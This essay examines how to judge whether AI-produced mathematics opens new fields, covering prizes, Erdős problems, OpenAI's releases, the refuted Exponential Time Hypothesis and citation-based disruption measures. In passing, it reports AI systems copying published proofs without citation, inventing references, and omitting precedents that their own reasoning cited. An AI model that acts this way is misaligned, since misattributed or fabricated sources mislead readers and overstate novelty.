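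The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from 2022 to 2023, required entrants to submit finished evidence, namely a task on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, along with the data. The judges awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each but no first or second prizes. In 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in total for previously unreported flaws, such as deception and reward hacking, in one of its open-weight models. Its judging criteria included novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight as well as severity, so a finding could earn credit for how others might use it.

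| Prize | Highest sum on offer | Highest sum paid |
|---|---|---|
| ELK | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | $100,000 | $16,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $100,000 | $5,000 |

The gaps might mean that no entry was good enough, or that judges hesitate to pay a large sum before they know what an idea will lead to. Either way, the payments are a poor measure of relative value. ARC's best-paid proposal got 20 times as much as an honourable mention, while the six researchers who compared 15 documents thought the best was worth at least 100,000 times as much as the worst. No organiser could pay prizes with that range. These contests also rewarded responses to a question someone else had asked. Stating the ELK problem gave other researchers something to work on, so it is a better candidate for a field-opening contribution than most of the answers, but no prize was on offer for it.

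### When answers become cheap

Before AI, a prize for an answer usually produced a new method as well. A well-known problem stayed open because familiar techniques had failed on it, so the person who solved it had often found a new one. Szemerédi's solution to one of Erdős's prize problems produced a reusable tool, though Erdős hadn't asked for one. The Clay Mathematics Institute relied on the same connection, and in its December statement it still says that the innovations needed to solve its problems typically reach far beyond them.

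AI has changed the cost of solving open problems. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had tried 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was the cost per attempt, then at $300 each the run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. If it was the cost per solution, an answer now costs less than many of Erdős's own prizes. Either cost is small compared with a mathematician's salary for the months or years a hard problem can take. Graham and his wife Fan Chung published about 200 of Erdős's problems in graph theory in 1998, and in almost two decades they had to pay for only three.

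An answer that takes little work to produce may still contain a valuable method, as the unit-distance result did. But an agent can also try known techniques on hundreds of problems and solve the few where one works. A prize for the answer pays the same in both cases. Difficulty has also become a worse guide, because Erdős estimated how hard problems would be for people, and an agent may take an afternoon to solve one that people couldn't solve for decades.

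In his October slides, *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) describes problem solving as a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. He argues that the proxy was largely accurate while proofs were scarce but has become misaligned now that they are abundant. As Tao (2026) put it in September, an agent reaches the solution "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed, and new targets located". People used to gain these while working toward a solution, often without admitting how much of the work was playful exploration.

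Tao (2026) also warns that good open problems may run out. He compares this to a country short of drinking water in the middle of an ocean, because anyone can invent problems but many aren't worth solving. For example, nobody knows the 10^10^10th digit of pi, and finding it would probably teach mathematicians nothing. A fruitful problem has to be hard enough that known techniques fail, but close enough to them that the failure is instructive. Tao argues that AI tools have flattened these differences in difficulty in many areas, which makes the next promising problem harder to find. AI companies make the search harder still by not disclosing what their systems failed to solve. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a large AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential.

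If so, researchers have a reason to keep good questions secret. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) reports that some colleagues will no longer post preprints and that trainees are rushing papers online for fear that someone else will carry out a strategy they have already outlined. He now advises his own students to be careful about sharing unfinished work. These are one mathematician's observations, so we can't tell from them how common the behaviour is. But sharing a good idea is clearly risky when proofs are fast and the credit goes to whoever proves something first.

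Tao's argument is weaker if people can still extract the method after an AI system has found the answer. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, already invite students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite OpenAI's October papers, which can be hard to understand and can lack citations. But someone has to do this work, and the usual prizes go to whoever solved the problem first. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves the theorem has a duty to do it, and should at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known.

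### Prizes for explanation and reuse

Tao (2026) has suggested that AI companies compete to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution, but it is difficult to decide who has won such a competition. Sanderson (2026) comes closer to a criterion in *If math is more than proof*. He wants universities to give credit for "motivated explanations", which explain how anyone would have thought of an idea. A proof can start with a definition that seems to come from nowhere, whereas in a motivated explanation the author must first establish the problem that the definition solves. The author may begin with a simple idea that fails and show how to repair it.

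Judges could check whether such an explanation makes the origin of each new idea clear. Sanderson accepts that their answer won't be as definite as a proof checker's result, but thinks it is close enough to use. A prize committee could also test the explanation by asking mathematicians from a neighbouring area to use it to apply the idea to a related problem. This would catch explanations that are pleasant to read but don't help anyone use the idea.

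Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for about five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a collection of introductions to active fields. He said winning a Fields Medal had made him feel freer to take on such work. A prize for explanatory work might give the same freedom to someone without a Fields Medal.

A prize for reuse would pay later, perhaps five or ten years after publication. The committee would look for independent researchers who used the method on problems its inventor hadn't considered, and ask them whether they could have managed without it. The American Mathematical Society's Steele Prize for Seminal Contribution to Research is similar, rewarding papers that have proved to be of lasting importance. To discourage secrecy, the committee could reserve a share for whoever posed the question or published the crucial earlier insight, much as the Clay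 rules allow. Auffinger points to a precedent in biology, where researchers and funders agreed to release genome data early, and later agreed to properly recognize the people who produced it.

More prizes might also concentrate rewards further among a few people. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, complains that mathematicians give ever larger sums to a few people, often more for productivity and reputation than for the substance of their work. A reuse prize could go to the same people, since researchers are more likely to try a method from someone they have heard of. A large prize would also give authors a reason to have friends or AI agents write papers that use their method. The committee would have to read those papers to check whether the method contributed to their results.

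## The case for examining methods and their reuse

Some mathematicians think everyone should judge AI results as the committee for a reuse prize would, by examining the methods and finding out who has used them. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, written in mid-2026, Thomas Bloom proposed asking whether the methods are new or a synthesis of existing ideas, whether they solve other problems, and whether they change how mathematicians understand an area or are tricks that work only once.

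Specialists can try to answer the novelty question as soon as a proof appears, by comparing it with older work. The other two questions take longer to answer because they depend on *uptake*, meaning what other researchers do with a result. Daniel Litt, who is on the same editorial board, expects that people will be able to evaluate many AI solutions only in retrospect, once someone has checked whether the model did something new or just scaled up existing ideas and computing power.

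Bloom also gave his own view of AI's progress so far. He thought that AI had used only existing ideas, though often in creative ways. Mathematicians specialise so narrowly that their knowledge has grown in spikes, with gaps between them, and AI had proved very good at filling the gaps. He compared what mathematicians know to a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains a given set of points. A rubber band stretched around pins on a board forms one. If the pins are at p₁ to pₙ, the hull contains every weighted average

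λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₙpₙ

where the weights λ are never negative and add up to 1. A new pin inside the band leaves the band where it was, while one outside stretches it. Bloom wanted to know whether AI could put a pin outside.

Comparing results to pins inside a band makes filling a gap look less useful than it can be. A new pin inside the band changes nothing around it, but a new connection in mathematics can give other people a tool. We therefore need to ask separately whether a result fills a gap and whether anyone has built on it.

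### Two Erdős problems

Erdős problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) for every number a in it. The example above scores about 0.91. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores higher than the set of all prime numbers. Erdős had also guessed that the highest possible score for primitive sets containing only large numbers approaches 1 as those numbers grow. Lichtman tried to prove that too but got stuck.

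In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and got a proof. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, everyone who had worked on the problem had started with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula well known in related areas that nobody had tried on this kind of question. Terence Tao said people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem may have been easier than expected. If they all began the same way, their failure is weak evidence about techniques they never tried.

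The model's own write-up was poor, so Lichtman and Tao had to work out what it meant and shorten it. Tao believes the proof gives mathematicians a new way to think about the structure of large numbers, but he considers its long-term significance undecided. Lichtman is more hopeful. He had suspected since graduate school that a cluster of such problems belonged together, and he thinks the method confirms it. Castelvecchi's *Nature* feature that May, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026), described the problem as one of the cases where mathematicians had begun to glimpse original thought in a model's output. The formula was old, and the original part was the choice of where to use it.

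The unit-distance conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved in May 2026, was much better known. Erdős had expected that for every ε greater than zero, the number of unit-distance pairs among n points would be below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough, and most mathematicians believed him. The model found arrangements with more pairs by using algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend ordinary fractions. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the construction intimidating. Timothy Gowers said that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended accepting it without hesitation.

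Mathematicians published a streamlined version alongside the original proof and substantially improved the result within weeks. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, later used related techniques on another of Erdős's conjectures, the sum-product conjecture. It concerns how many different sums and products can be made from pairs of numbers in a set, where a number can be paired with itself. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős thought that at least one of the two counts must be high for any large set. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than he expected. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers.

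This is strong evidence of uptake, because mathematicians outside OpenAI used the approach on a different problem. Bloom also credits the counterexample with adding deep results from class field theory, a branch of algebraic number theory, to the toolkit of combinatorialists. Yet he describes it as a connection to existing work, which puts it inside his hull. If so, AI can give a field new tools without pushing the hull outward. The four mathematicians may have needed the details of the model's proof, or only the hint that number theory would help, and it is harder to tell which.

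### What 38 problem families contain

OpenAI's October release is a better test of Bloom's picture because it came after his remark and was far larger. Most readers looked at the answers, but Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked for methods. Xie picked the 38 families with the most prominent problems, out of 372 in the release, and searched them for "instruments", meaning lemmas, constructions and proof mechanisms that might be useful outside the proofs that introduced them.

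An AI system, Claude Fable 5.1, did the initial reading. For each family it generally picked out up to three devices, traced them through the proof, compared them with earlier literature, and gave one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| New | The comparison found no precedent for the device, even if its parts are classical |
| New combination | The ingredients are established, but their combination or application appears new |
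| Incremental | The device refines or varies an established technique |
| Unclear | The available text and comparisons didn't support a definite verdict |

Xie gives no totals because many families have mixed labels, such as "combination leaning new". Of the 38 families, 20 have labels containing the word "combination", and 11 of those labels also describe something as new. Another 17 labels describe the main device as new without mentioning combination, and one is "incremental".

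Many of the combinations apply an established theorem in a different setting. One paper concerns a conjecture of Sarvadaman Chowla, which implies that whether a number has an even or odd count of prime factors is unrelated to whether the next number's count is even or odd. That paper's proof uses a 2009 theorem about patterns that simple logic circuits can't detect. Another paper uses a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to settle a question about Thompson's group F, a much-studied object in algebra.

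A good candidate for something outside the hull is the proof that no algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The usual plan for extending that result was to use equations to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. OpenAI's paper takes a different route:

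1. Suppose someone had a procedure that could decide the question for fractions.
2. One search tries whole numbers one after another and stops if they solve the equation.
3. A second search, running alongside it, uses the procedure to test longer and longer finite lists of conditions, and stops if a test fails.
4. If the equation has no solution in whole numbers, one of these tests must eventually fail.

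One of the two searches therefore always stops, so the procedure for fractions would also decide the question for whole numbers, which is impossible. The survey found no earlier argument with this structure. But when Xie wrote, the proof had no Lean version and relied on two other OpenAI papers that nobody had verified.

The verdicts are useful for deciding where to look, but they are weak evidence of novelty. Under Xie's definitions, a device made entirely of classical parts can be "new", so that category is hard to distinguish from "new combination". For some families, the AI system relied partly on its existing knowledge instead of a fresh literature search. Xie later reviewed the mathematics with help from GPT-6 but did not independently validate the verdicts. Some methods also look newer in the papers than they are. A paper on charged particles uses an idea related to work by Cheverry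 and Ibrahim. The AI's reasoning summary cites them six times, but the paper doesn't mention them.

OpenAI withdrew three papers after their release, which reduced the total from 722 to 719, and The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that others needed correction. A wrong proof can still contain a good lemma, but people have to check the lemma before they use it.

Xie tested one of the instruments by reusing it. One paper in the release describes a problem that is hard for circuits with three layers of AND and OR gates. For any constant A, such a circuit needs more than 2^(A√n) gates once the input length n is large enough. An important lemma in the proof controls how a logical formula simplifies when some of its inputs are fixed at random, regardless of how many clauses the formula has. Xie combined the lemma with older techniques and obtained a lower bound for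 the same problem at every fixed depth D of at least 3:

2^(c(n log n / log log n)^(1/(D−1)))

Here c is a positive constant that depends on D. The lemma was therefore useful beyond the theorem it came from, although Xie leaves the full proof to a separate paper. This is weaker evidence of field-opening than the sum-product result, because the problem is the same and Xie was looking for something to reuse.

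The survey found no new conjectures and no new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks on which mathematicians have built large research programmes. We would expect this if Bloom's picture is right, but a release organised around famous open problems isn't the most likely place to find a new theory, and the survey covered only about a tenth of the families.

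### The hull after the Riemann hypothesis

Number theorists had expected that ruling out zeros of the zeta function in a wide strip would take new concepts. OpenAI's October proof used none, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he had developed with Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University. The proof is therefore inside the hull of known ideas, but Radziwiłł described its implications as staggering because, in a sense, most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result.

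Those implications are mostly evidence that the result is important. Mathematicians had spent decades proving theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and many of these became unconditional once the weaker result was proved, which completed a great deal of existing work at once. Whether the proof also opened a field depends on what people do with its method, which connects areas of number theory in a way researchers had not done before.

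Nobody can yet say whether the November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is inside the hull. McBurnett (2026) points out in *After the heroes* that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code that no human has read through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Levent Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge himself called it slop.

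Judging results by their methods has a serious limitation, because people can't assess or reuse a method until someone has extracted it from the proof. Tao calls part of this work canonicalization, giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Until the method is extracted, no one can tell whether the 17 million lines contain a new concept or just many familiar steps.

### Overturning a hypothesis

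An AI result can also show that a widely accepted belief was wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true. Trying every combination of true and false for n variables takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis allowed faster algorithms, but held that for a single constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

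Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any fixed c > 0 the algorithm is faster than 2^(cn) once n is large enough. But the ratio shrinks slowly. If we use natural logarithms and ignore the constant hidden in the O, it is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10^100. The result matters for what is possible in principle, but it is unlikely to speed up any practical calculation.

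Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. This suggests that specialists could have found such a proof much earlier with familiar tools. It may have helped that the AI systems tried something most people had not, as with Erdős problem 1196.

After the refutation, many theorems that used the hypothesis as a premise no longer support their conclusions. For example, researchers had proved that if the hypothesis is true, finding the largest fully connected group in a network of n points takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive c. That theorem is still correct, but because its premise is false, it no longer gives a reason to think the problem is that hard.

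The refutation reopens old questions that the hypothesis seemed to settle, but that alone does not make it a field-opening contribution. It would be one if its method led to new algorithms or new questions. Bernardo Subercaseaux has already noticed one further consequence, which is that the result improves on the obvious way for an ordinary computer to simulate one that can always guess correctly. OpenAI also plans to work with Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the proof, and they are among the people most likely to find other uses for it.

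The hypothesis shows that a contribution can open a field without being true. Researchers derived hardness results from it for more than 25 years, and those results became a large part of the study of how fast algorithms can be. The proof that it is false is correct, but it has not yet given researchers nearly as much to work on.

The refutation might also make researchers less confident in similar conjectures. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) discusses one such conjecture, about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A clever algorithm takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and most researchers believe that no algorithm can do substantially better. Some 15 to 20 other problems have fast algorithms only if 3SUM does. A major reason for this belief about 3SUM is that many people have tried and failed to find a faster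 algorithm, which was also true of 3-SAT. The refutation doesn't disprove the 3SUM conjecture, but it gives people a reason to look for a faster algorithm again.

### Whether recombination can open a field

Most of these results join existing ideas, so how we classify them depends on whether joining existing ideas can open a field. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, makes the best argument that it can't. AI does well on established problems, he argues, because people have already formulated the questions, developed the concepts and built up a large stock of methods. A system can search that stock, combine techniques and test possible routes to a proof. This work does not include creating new concepts, questions or fields.

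Klainerman's example is the problem of solving polynomial equations. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of degree five or higher. That settled the question, but mathematicians have essentially forgotten his original proof. Évariste Galois then explained why no such formula exists by connecting each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. His framework transformed algebra and became fundamental throughout mathematics. On this view, an AI system could solve any number of problems like Abel's without ever producing a theory like Galois's.

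Klainerman also doubts that an optimising system could aim for such a theory. Developers train AI systems to reduce a loss function, a number that measures how far the system is from its objective. He asks what the loss function would be for discovering algebra or calculus. In August, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as acknowledging that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics.

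Klainerman also gives one of the best examples for the other side, Cartesian geometry, which joined two existing subjects by translating geometric problems into algebraic equations. At first glance, he writes, it only proved old theorems. It later changed the relation between geometry and algebra, helped prepare the way for calculus and gave physics a mathematical language. Someone using Bloom's hull in the 1630s might reasonably have classified Cartesian geometry as filling a gap. Galois also built on earlier work, since Joseph-Louis Lagrange had studied rearrangements of an equation's solutions about 60 years before.

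The best argument for recombination is that many fields start with a connection and acquire their own concepts later, when people work out why the connection holds. If so, a proof that contains no new concept could still open a field. Klainerman comes close to accepting this. He says that if he found an AI proof interesting, he would digest it, identify its essential ideas and develop them into concepts that reach beyond the original problem. The field would then have started with the AI's connection, though Klainerman would deserve credit for the concepts.

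AI may eventually do that work too. Tsimerman, who has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, predicted in July 2026 that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. The four cases cannot settle the disagreement, because in each one the AI worked on a question that people had already asked.

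Both arguments also depend on famous examples, which are easy to find for either side. Few people remember the many combinations that led nowhere, so the examples can't show how often recombination opens a field.

### Measuring the gaps that papers open

*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (Kedrick, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines which combinations of research topics lead to more research. It uses 34.4 million papers published between 1900 and 2020 to build a network of topics for each of 19 disciplines. Two topics are linked from the date of the first paper that deals with both.

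Suppose earlier papers have linked topic A to B, B to C, and C to D. A new paper that links A to D completes a ring with no link across the middle. Kedrick and colleagues call the empty middle a knowledge gap. If a later paper links A to C, the ring becomes two triangles, which the method treats as filled, so the gap closes. If the new paper had linked A to C instead of A to D, it would also have made a new combination, but it would have completed a triangle and left no gap. The researchers found these rings with persistent homology, a mathematical technique that tracks when holes in a growing network appear and disappear.

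Their gap openers resemble field-opening contributions because they leave work for other researchers. For example, in 1994 Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a small instance of the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Earlier papers connected DNA to such problems only indirectly, through DNA sequencing, image processing and logic circuits. Adleman's paper linked the two directly and started the field of DNA computing. Just over two years later, other researchers closed the gap by connecting DNA computing to logic circuits.

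More than a quarter of the papers combined two topics for the first time, but only 0.84% of all papers, or roughly one in thirty of those with a new combination, opened a gap. Gap openers were still twice as common as when the researchers assigned topics to papers at random, which suggests that network growth alone doesn't explain them.

The study compared the later influence of gap openers with that of papers with no new topic combinations, adjusting for field, year, team size and number of references. Gap openers had 57% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% of papers from their field and year, and scored 2.1 percentile points higher on disruption. Papers with new combinations that opened no gap were no more likely than the comparison papers to reach the top 1%. Gap openers outperformed both groups in most of the tests that Kedrick and colleagues repeated with five other databases.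 The only clear exception was disruption in PubMed, where papers with other new combinations scored slightly higher.

These findings support both sides of the dispute over recombination. Most new combinations don't open a gap, as someone who shares Klainerman's doubts might expect, but a few do, and later researchers use those papers more. The study can't show that most fields began with recombination, because it covers only links between topics and can't detect a field that started with an entirely new concept.

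The differences are also too small to identify field-opening papers one by one. With 57% higher odds, a paper's chance of reaching the top 1% rises from about 1% to about 1.6%. Two of the study's main measures of influence are citations and the disruption index, so the study shares some of their faults.

Hindsight may also have contributed to the result. The main database assigned standard topic labels to old papers, and a subject that later flourished is more likely to have its own label. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on physics papers with topics taken directly from the text. The association with high citation counts was stronger with these topics (odds ratio 3.20) than with the physics journals' official subject codes (1.45).

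The study also departs from Bloom's picture by suggesting that a paper linking two familiar topics can still leave an empty region that others want to explore. A result can thus open new work without pushing the hull outward, though that work may take a while to appear. Gap openers received 6.1% fewer citations than the comparison papers in their first five years, overtook them after about eight, and had 31.4% more after twenty. A lack of follow-up in the first few years is therefore weak evidence that a result opened nothing.

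## Whether the measures carry over to machine-written research

The gap-opener study used data only up to 2020, and most other research on these measures also covers papers written and cited by people. AI systems may choose references differently than people do, and other AI systems may overtake their results within weeks. We need to know whether the measures work on machine-written research, and whether any of them yields a score soon enough to act on.

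### Disruption scores and AI-assisted writing

In *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, Yan and Ni (2026) examined about two million articles from 2021 to 2024, with biomedicine over-represented. They estimated what share of each article's text resembled a language model's output and compared articles by the same author in the same field. They scored the articles using the disruption index without n_k and counted citations from the first 12, 18 or 24 months. They also measured breadth, which is zero if all of an article's references come from one field and rises as the references spread more evenly over more fields.

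The table gives the results for the 18-month window. Each figure is the difference associated with going from no AI-like text to entirely AI-like text.

| Year of publication | Difference in disruption score | Difference in breadth of references |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −0.165 | 1.277 |
| 2022 | −0.002 | 1.225 |
| 2023 | 0.274 | 0.739 |
| 2024 | 0.335 | 0.455 |

In 2024, an extra 10 percentage points of AI-like text was associated with a score about 0.03 higher. Articles with more of this text still drew on a wider range of fields than other articles, but the gap had shrunk by almost two thirds. Yan and Ni suggest that AI may help authors combine works that are already close to their subject. They warn that the study can't establish cause, that AI-like text doesn't reliably show who used AI, and that the index describes citation patterns, not the content of ideas.

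The timing is not clear-cut. The figure rose by 0.163 between 2021 and 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. Yan and Ni also checked those two years separately and found no change, which is hard to reconcile with the table. One possible explanation for the early rise is that articles from 2022 collected many of their citations in 2023 and 2024, when the researchers citing them could already use ChatGPT.

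### New ideas or new reference lists

A paper's score can rise because its authors cited works that later authors rarely cite, even if its ideas are no more original. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used data up to June 2024 and found small changes in what authors cited after their preprints first showed signs of AI-assisted writing. These authors became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months younger and had 2.3% less citation impact. Later authors are probably less likely to cite such works, which would move some citations from n_j to n_i.

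Longer reference lists should have the opposite effect. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, studied 69,209 health informatics papers and found that AI-assisted ones listed more references, on more varied topics. Yan and Ni did not adjust for list length, because it is part of how the index works and adjusting might remove some of what they wanted to measure. That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell how much of the rise came from changes in referencing.

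Low citation counts don't seem to explain the result. When Yan and Ni kept only articles with at least five citations, the differences were 0.397 for 2023 and 0.344 for 2024.

The finding appears to contradict a prediction in *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2024), but the evidence is weak because the score that rose depends on reference lists. Li, Lin and Wu expected AI to speed up the decline of disruptive work unless science changed its priorities, because AI helps people recombine what they remember, whereas displacing an old idea takes selective forgetting.

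### More impact for scientists, fewer topics for science

A much larger study looked at AI as a research tool instead of a writing aid. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 onwards. They trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI methods, and checked its classifications against experts' labels. It found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

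Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. The advantage in papers and citations remained when the study compared people with similar early careers, though AI users may still have differed in other ways, such as their access to data.

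Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by embedding the papers, drawing batches of them and calculating how much of the embedding space each batch spanned. Batches of AI papers spanned 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The researchers' main explanation is that AI attracts scientists to problems with plenty of data.

Papers that cited the same AI-assisted paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues regard dense citation among follow-up papers as characteristic of an emerging field. The disruption index doesn't measure whether follow-up papers cite each other, so a paper with 100 unconnected follow-ups can get the same score as one with 100 that build on each other's results. AI-assisted papers could therefore score as more disruptive while fewer of them start a field.

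The study leaves out mathematics and computer science, and most of the AI in it is older machine learning that people applied to their own questions. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) tested agents more directly by having them generate ideas from the same starting papers in many research areas. The ideas were coherent and grounded in the literature, but they didn't substantially expand the frontier.

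### One result with two scores

An AI system that does the mathematics itself may cite very little. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures sampled at random from recent mathematics papers. They asked for citations on the first attempt, but the median response cited only two works besides the paper that contained the conjecture.

Suppose a mathematician and an AI system each write up the same proof. The mathematician cites 30 earlier works and the AI system cites three. Suppose also that later authors behave as in the earlier example about reference lists: 100 papers cite the proof, each with a 5% chance of also citing any given reference, and each reference brings in 20 other papers. The mathematician's version then scores −0.08, like the paper with 30 references in that example. About 86 of the 100 papers would cite none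 of the AI system's three references, so its version scores

(86 − 14) / (100 + 60) = 0.45

The first version scores as consolidating and the second as highly disruptive, although later authors used the proof in exactly the same way.

The gap could also go the other way. If the AI system's three references are famous works that 30% of later papers cite, only about 34 of the 100 cite the proof alone, and the score falls to −0.20. This could well happen because *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real works cited by ten language models had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for typical works in the same fields. So we can't correct for machine citing habits by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

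### Other ways machine citing could distort the scores

Nobody has measured how strongly the following habits affect disruption scores for machine-written research, but the formula implies that each could matter.

An invented reference adds nothing to n_j or n_k, because nobody can cite a work that doesn't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. From the rise in references that matched no known work, they estimated that the archives they studied would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. In August 2025 the estimated rate on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and computing, was 0.39%, or about one invented reference for every eight or nine papers with 30 references each. Invented references at that rate would hardly change an average score, but they can greatly change the score of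 a single paper that has many of them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a surgery paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. With the same 5% chance as before, about 54 of 100 later papers would cite the surgery paper but none of its references, compared with 21 if all its references were real.

*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) reports that in the second round of First Proof, AI systems sometimes solved a problem by translating a published proof line by line without citing it. If the copy doesn't cite the original, later papers that cite both count towards the copy's n_i, the number of papers that cite it but none of its references. A copy could therefore score as disruptive because it doesn't cite the proof it was translated from.

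OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. If later papers cite both refutations, each one's score will depend heavily on whether it cites the other, as happened with the J/psi papers. More such pairs are likely while companies use similar systems on the same famous problems. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* offers a measure that can identify simultaneous discoveries, but it relies on the papers that cite them, so it can't help in the first few weeks.

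If a company releases hundreds of papers that cite some of a human-written paper's references but not the paper itself, n_k grows and the paper's score moves towards zero. Papers in one release can also cite each other. For example, four of OpenAI's October papers cited the zeta function result. An analyst could exclude citations from the same release or company, much as some studies exclude self-citations.

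An agent can cite a paper because a search returned it, even if the paper had no effect on the work. Suppose agents write the 100 later papers in the proof example and cite so little else that the 5% chance falls to 1%. If nothing else changes, the mathematician's version rises from −0.08 to 0.07. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that models choose different works depending on the purpose of the citation, and favour highly cited ones when citing to support a claim. Evidence about people who use AI is more mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references also leaned towards prominent authors in their real ones, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters cited slightly less prominent work. This may be because careful authors use AI to find obscure papers while careless ones accept whatever it suggests.

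Judging results by uptake instead of scores avoids only some of these problems. A person can read later papers to see whether they used the method, but will have more papers to read as agents write more.

### Five years against six weeks

Only about six weeks separated OpenAI's result on the zeta function from Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. A five-year citation window is about 40 times as long. Prizes aren't much faster, since the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding one.

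Shortening the window makes the index less reliable. Chen, Bornmann and Bu (2025), in *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows*, compared early scores with final ones in economics, physics, immunology and nursing. They scored a paper only once it had at least five references and five citations. About half of the papers had a score with the same sign as their final one after three years, about 70% after five years, and over 80% after ten. Many of the others had not yet collected five citations, which took about four years on average in economics, and so had no score.

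Identifying the most disruptive papers is slower still. Of the economics papers that ended up in the top tenth, a little over 60% were already there after five years, compared with about half in the other three fields. Scores for individual papers can take even longer to settle. In Leibel and Bornmann's four examples, the sodium condensate paper took five years to reach a stable score, and the scores of two papers from 1991 still seemed unsettled after 15.

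An early high score is more informative than an early low one. Nearly 70% of the economics papers that scored in the top tenth in their year of publication also ended up in the top tenth. Few papers collect five citations in that first year, but a celebrated AI result might do so in days. The 70% figure comes from papers that people cited at the usual pace, though, and might not hold if most of the early citations come from the same release.

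### How well early verdicts hold up

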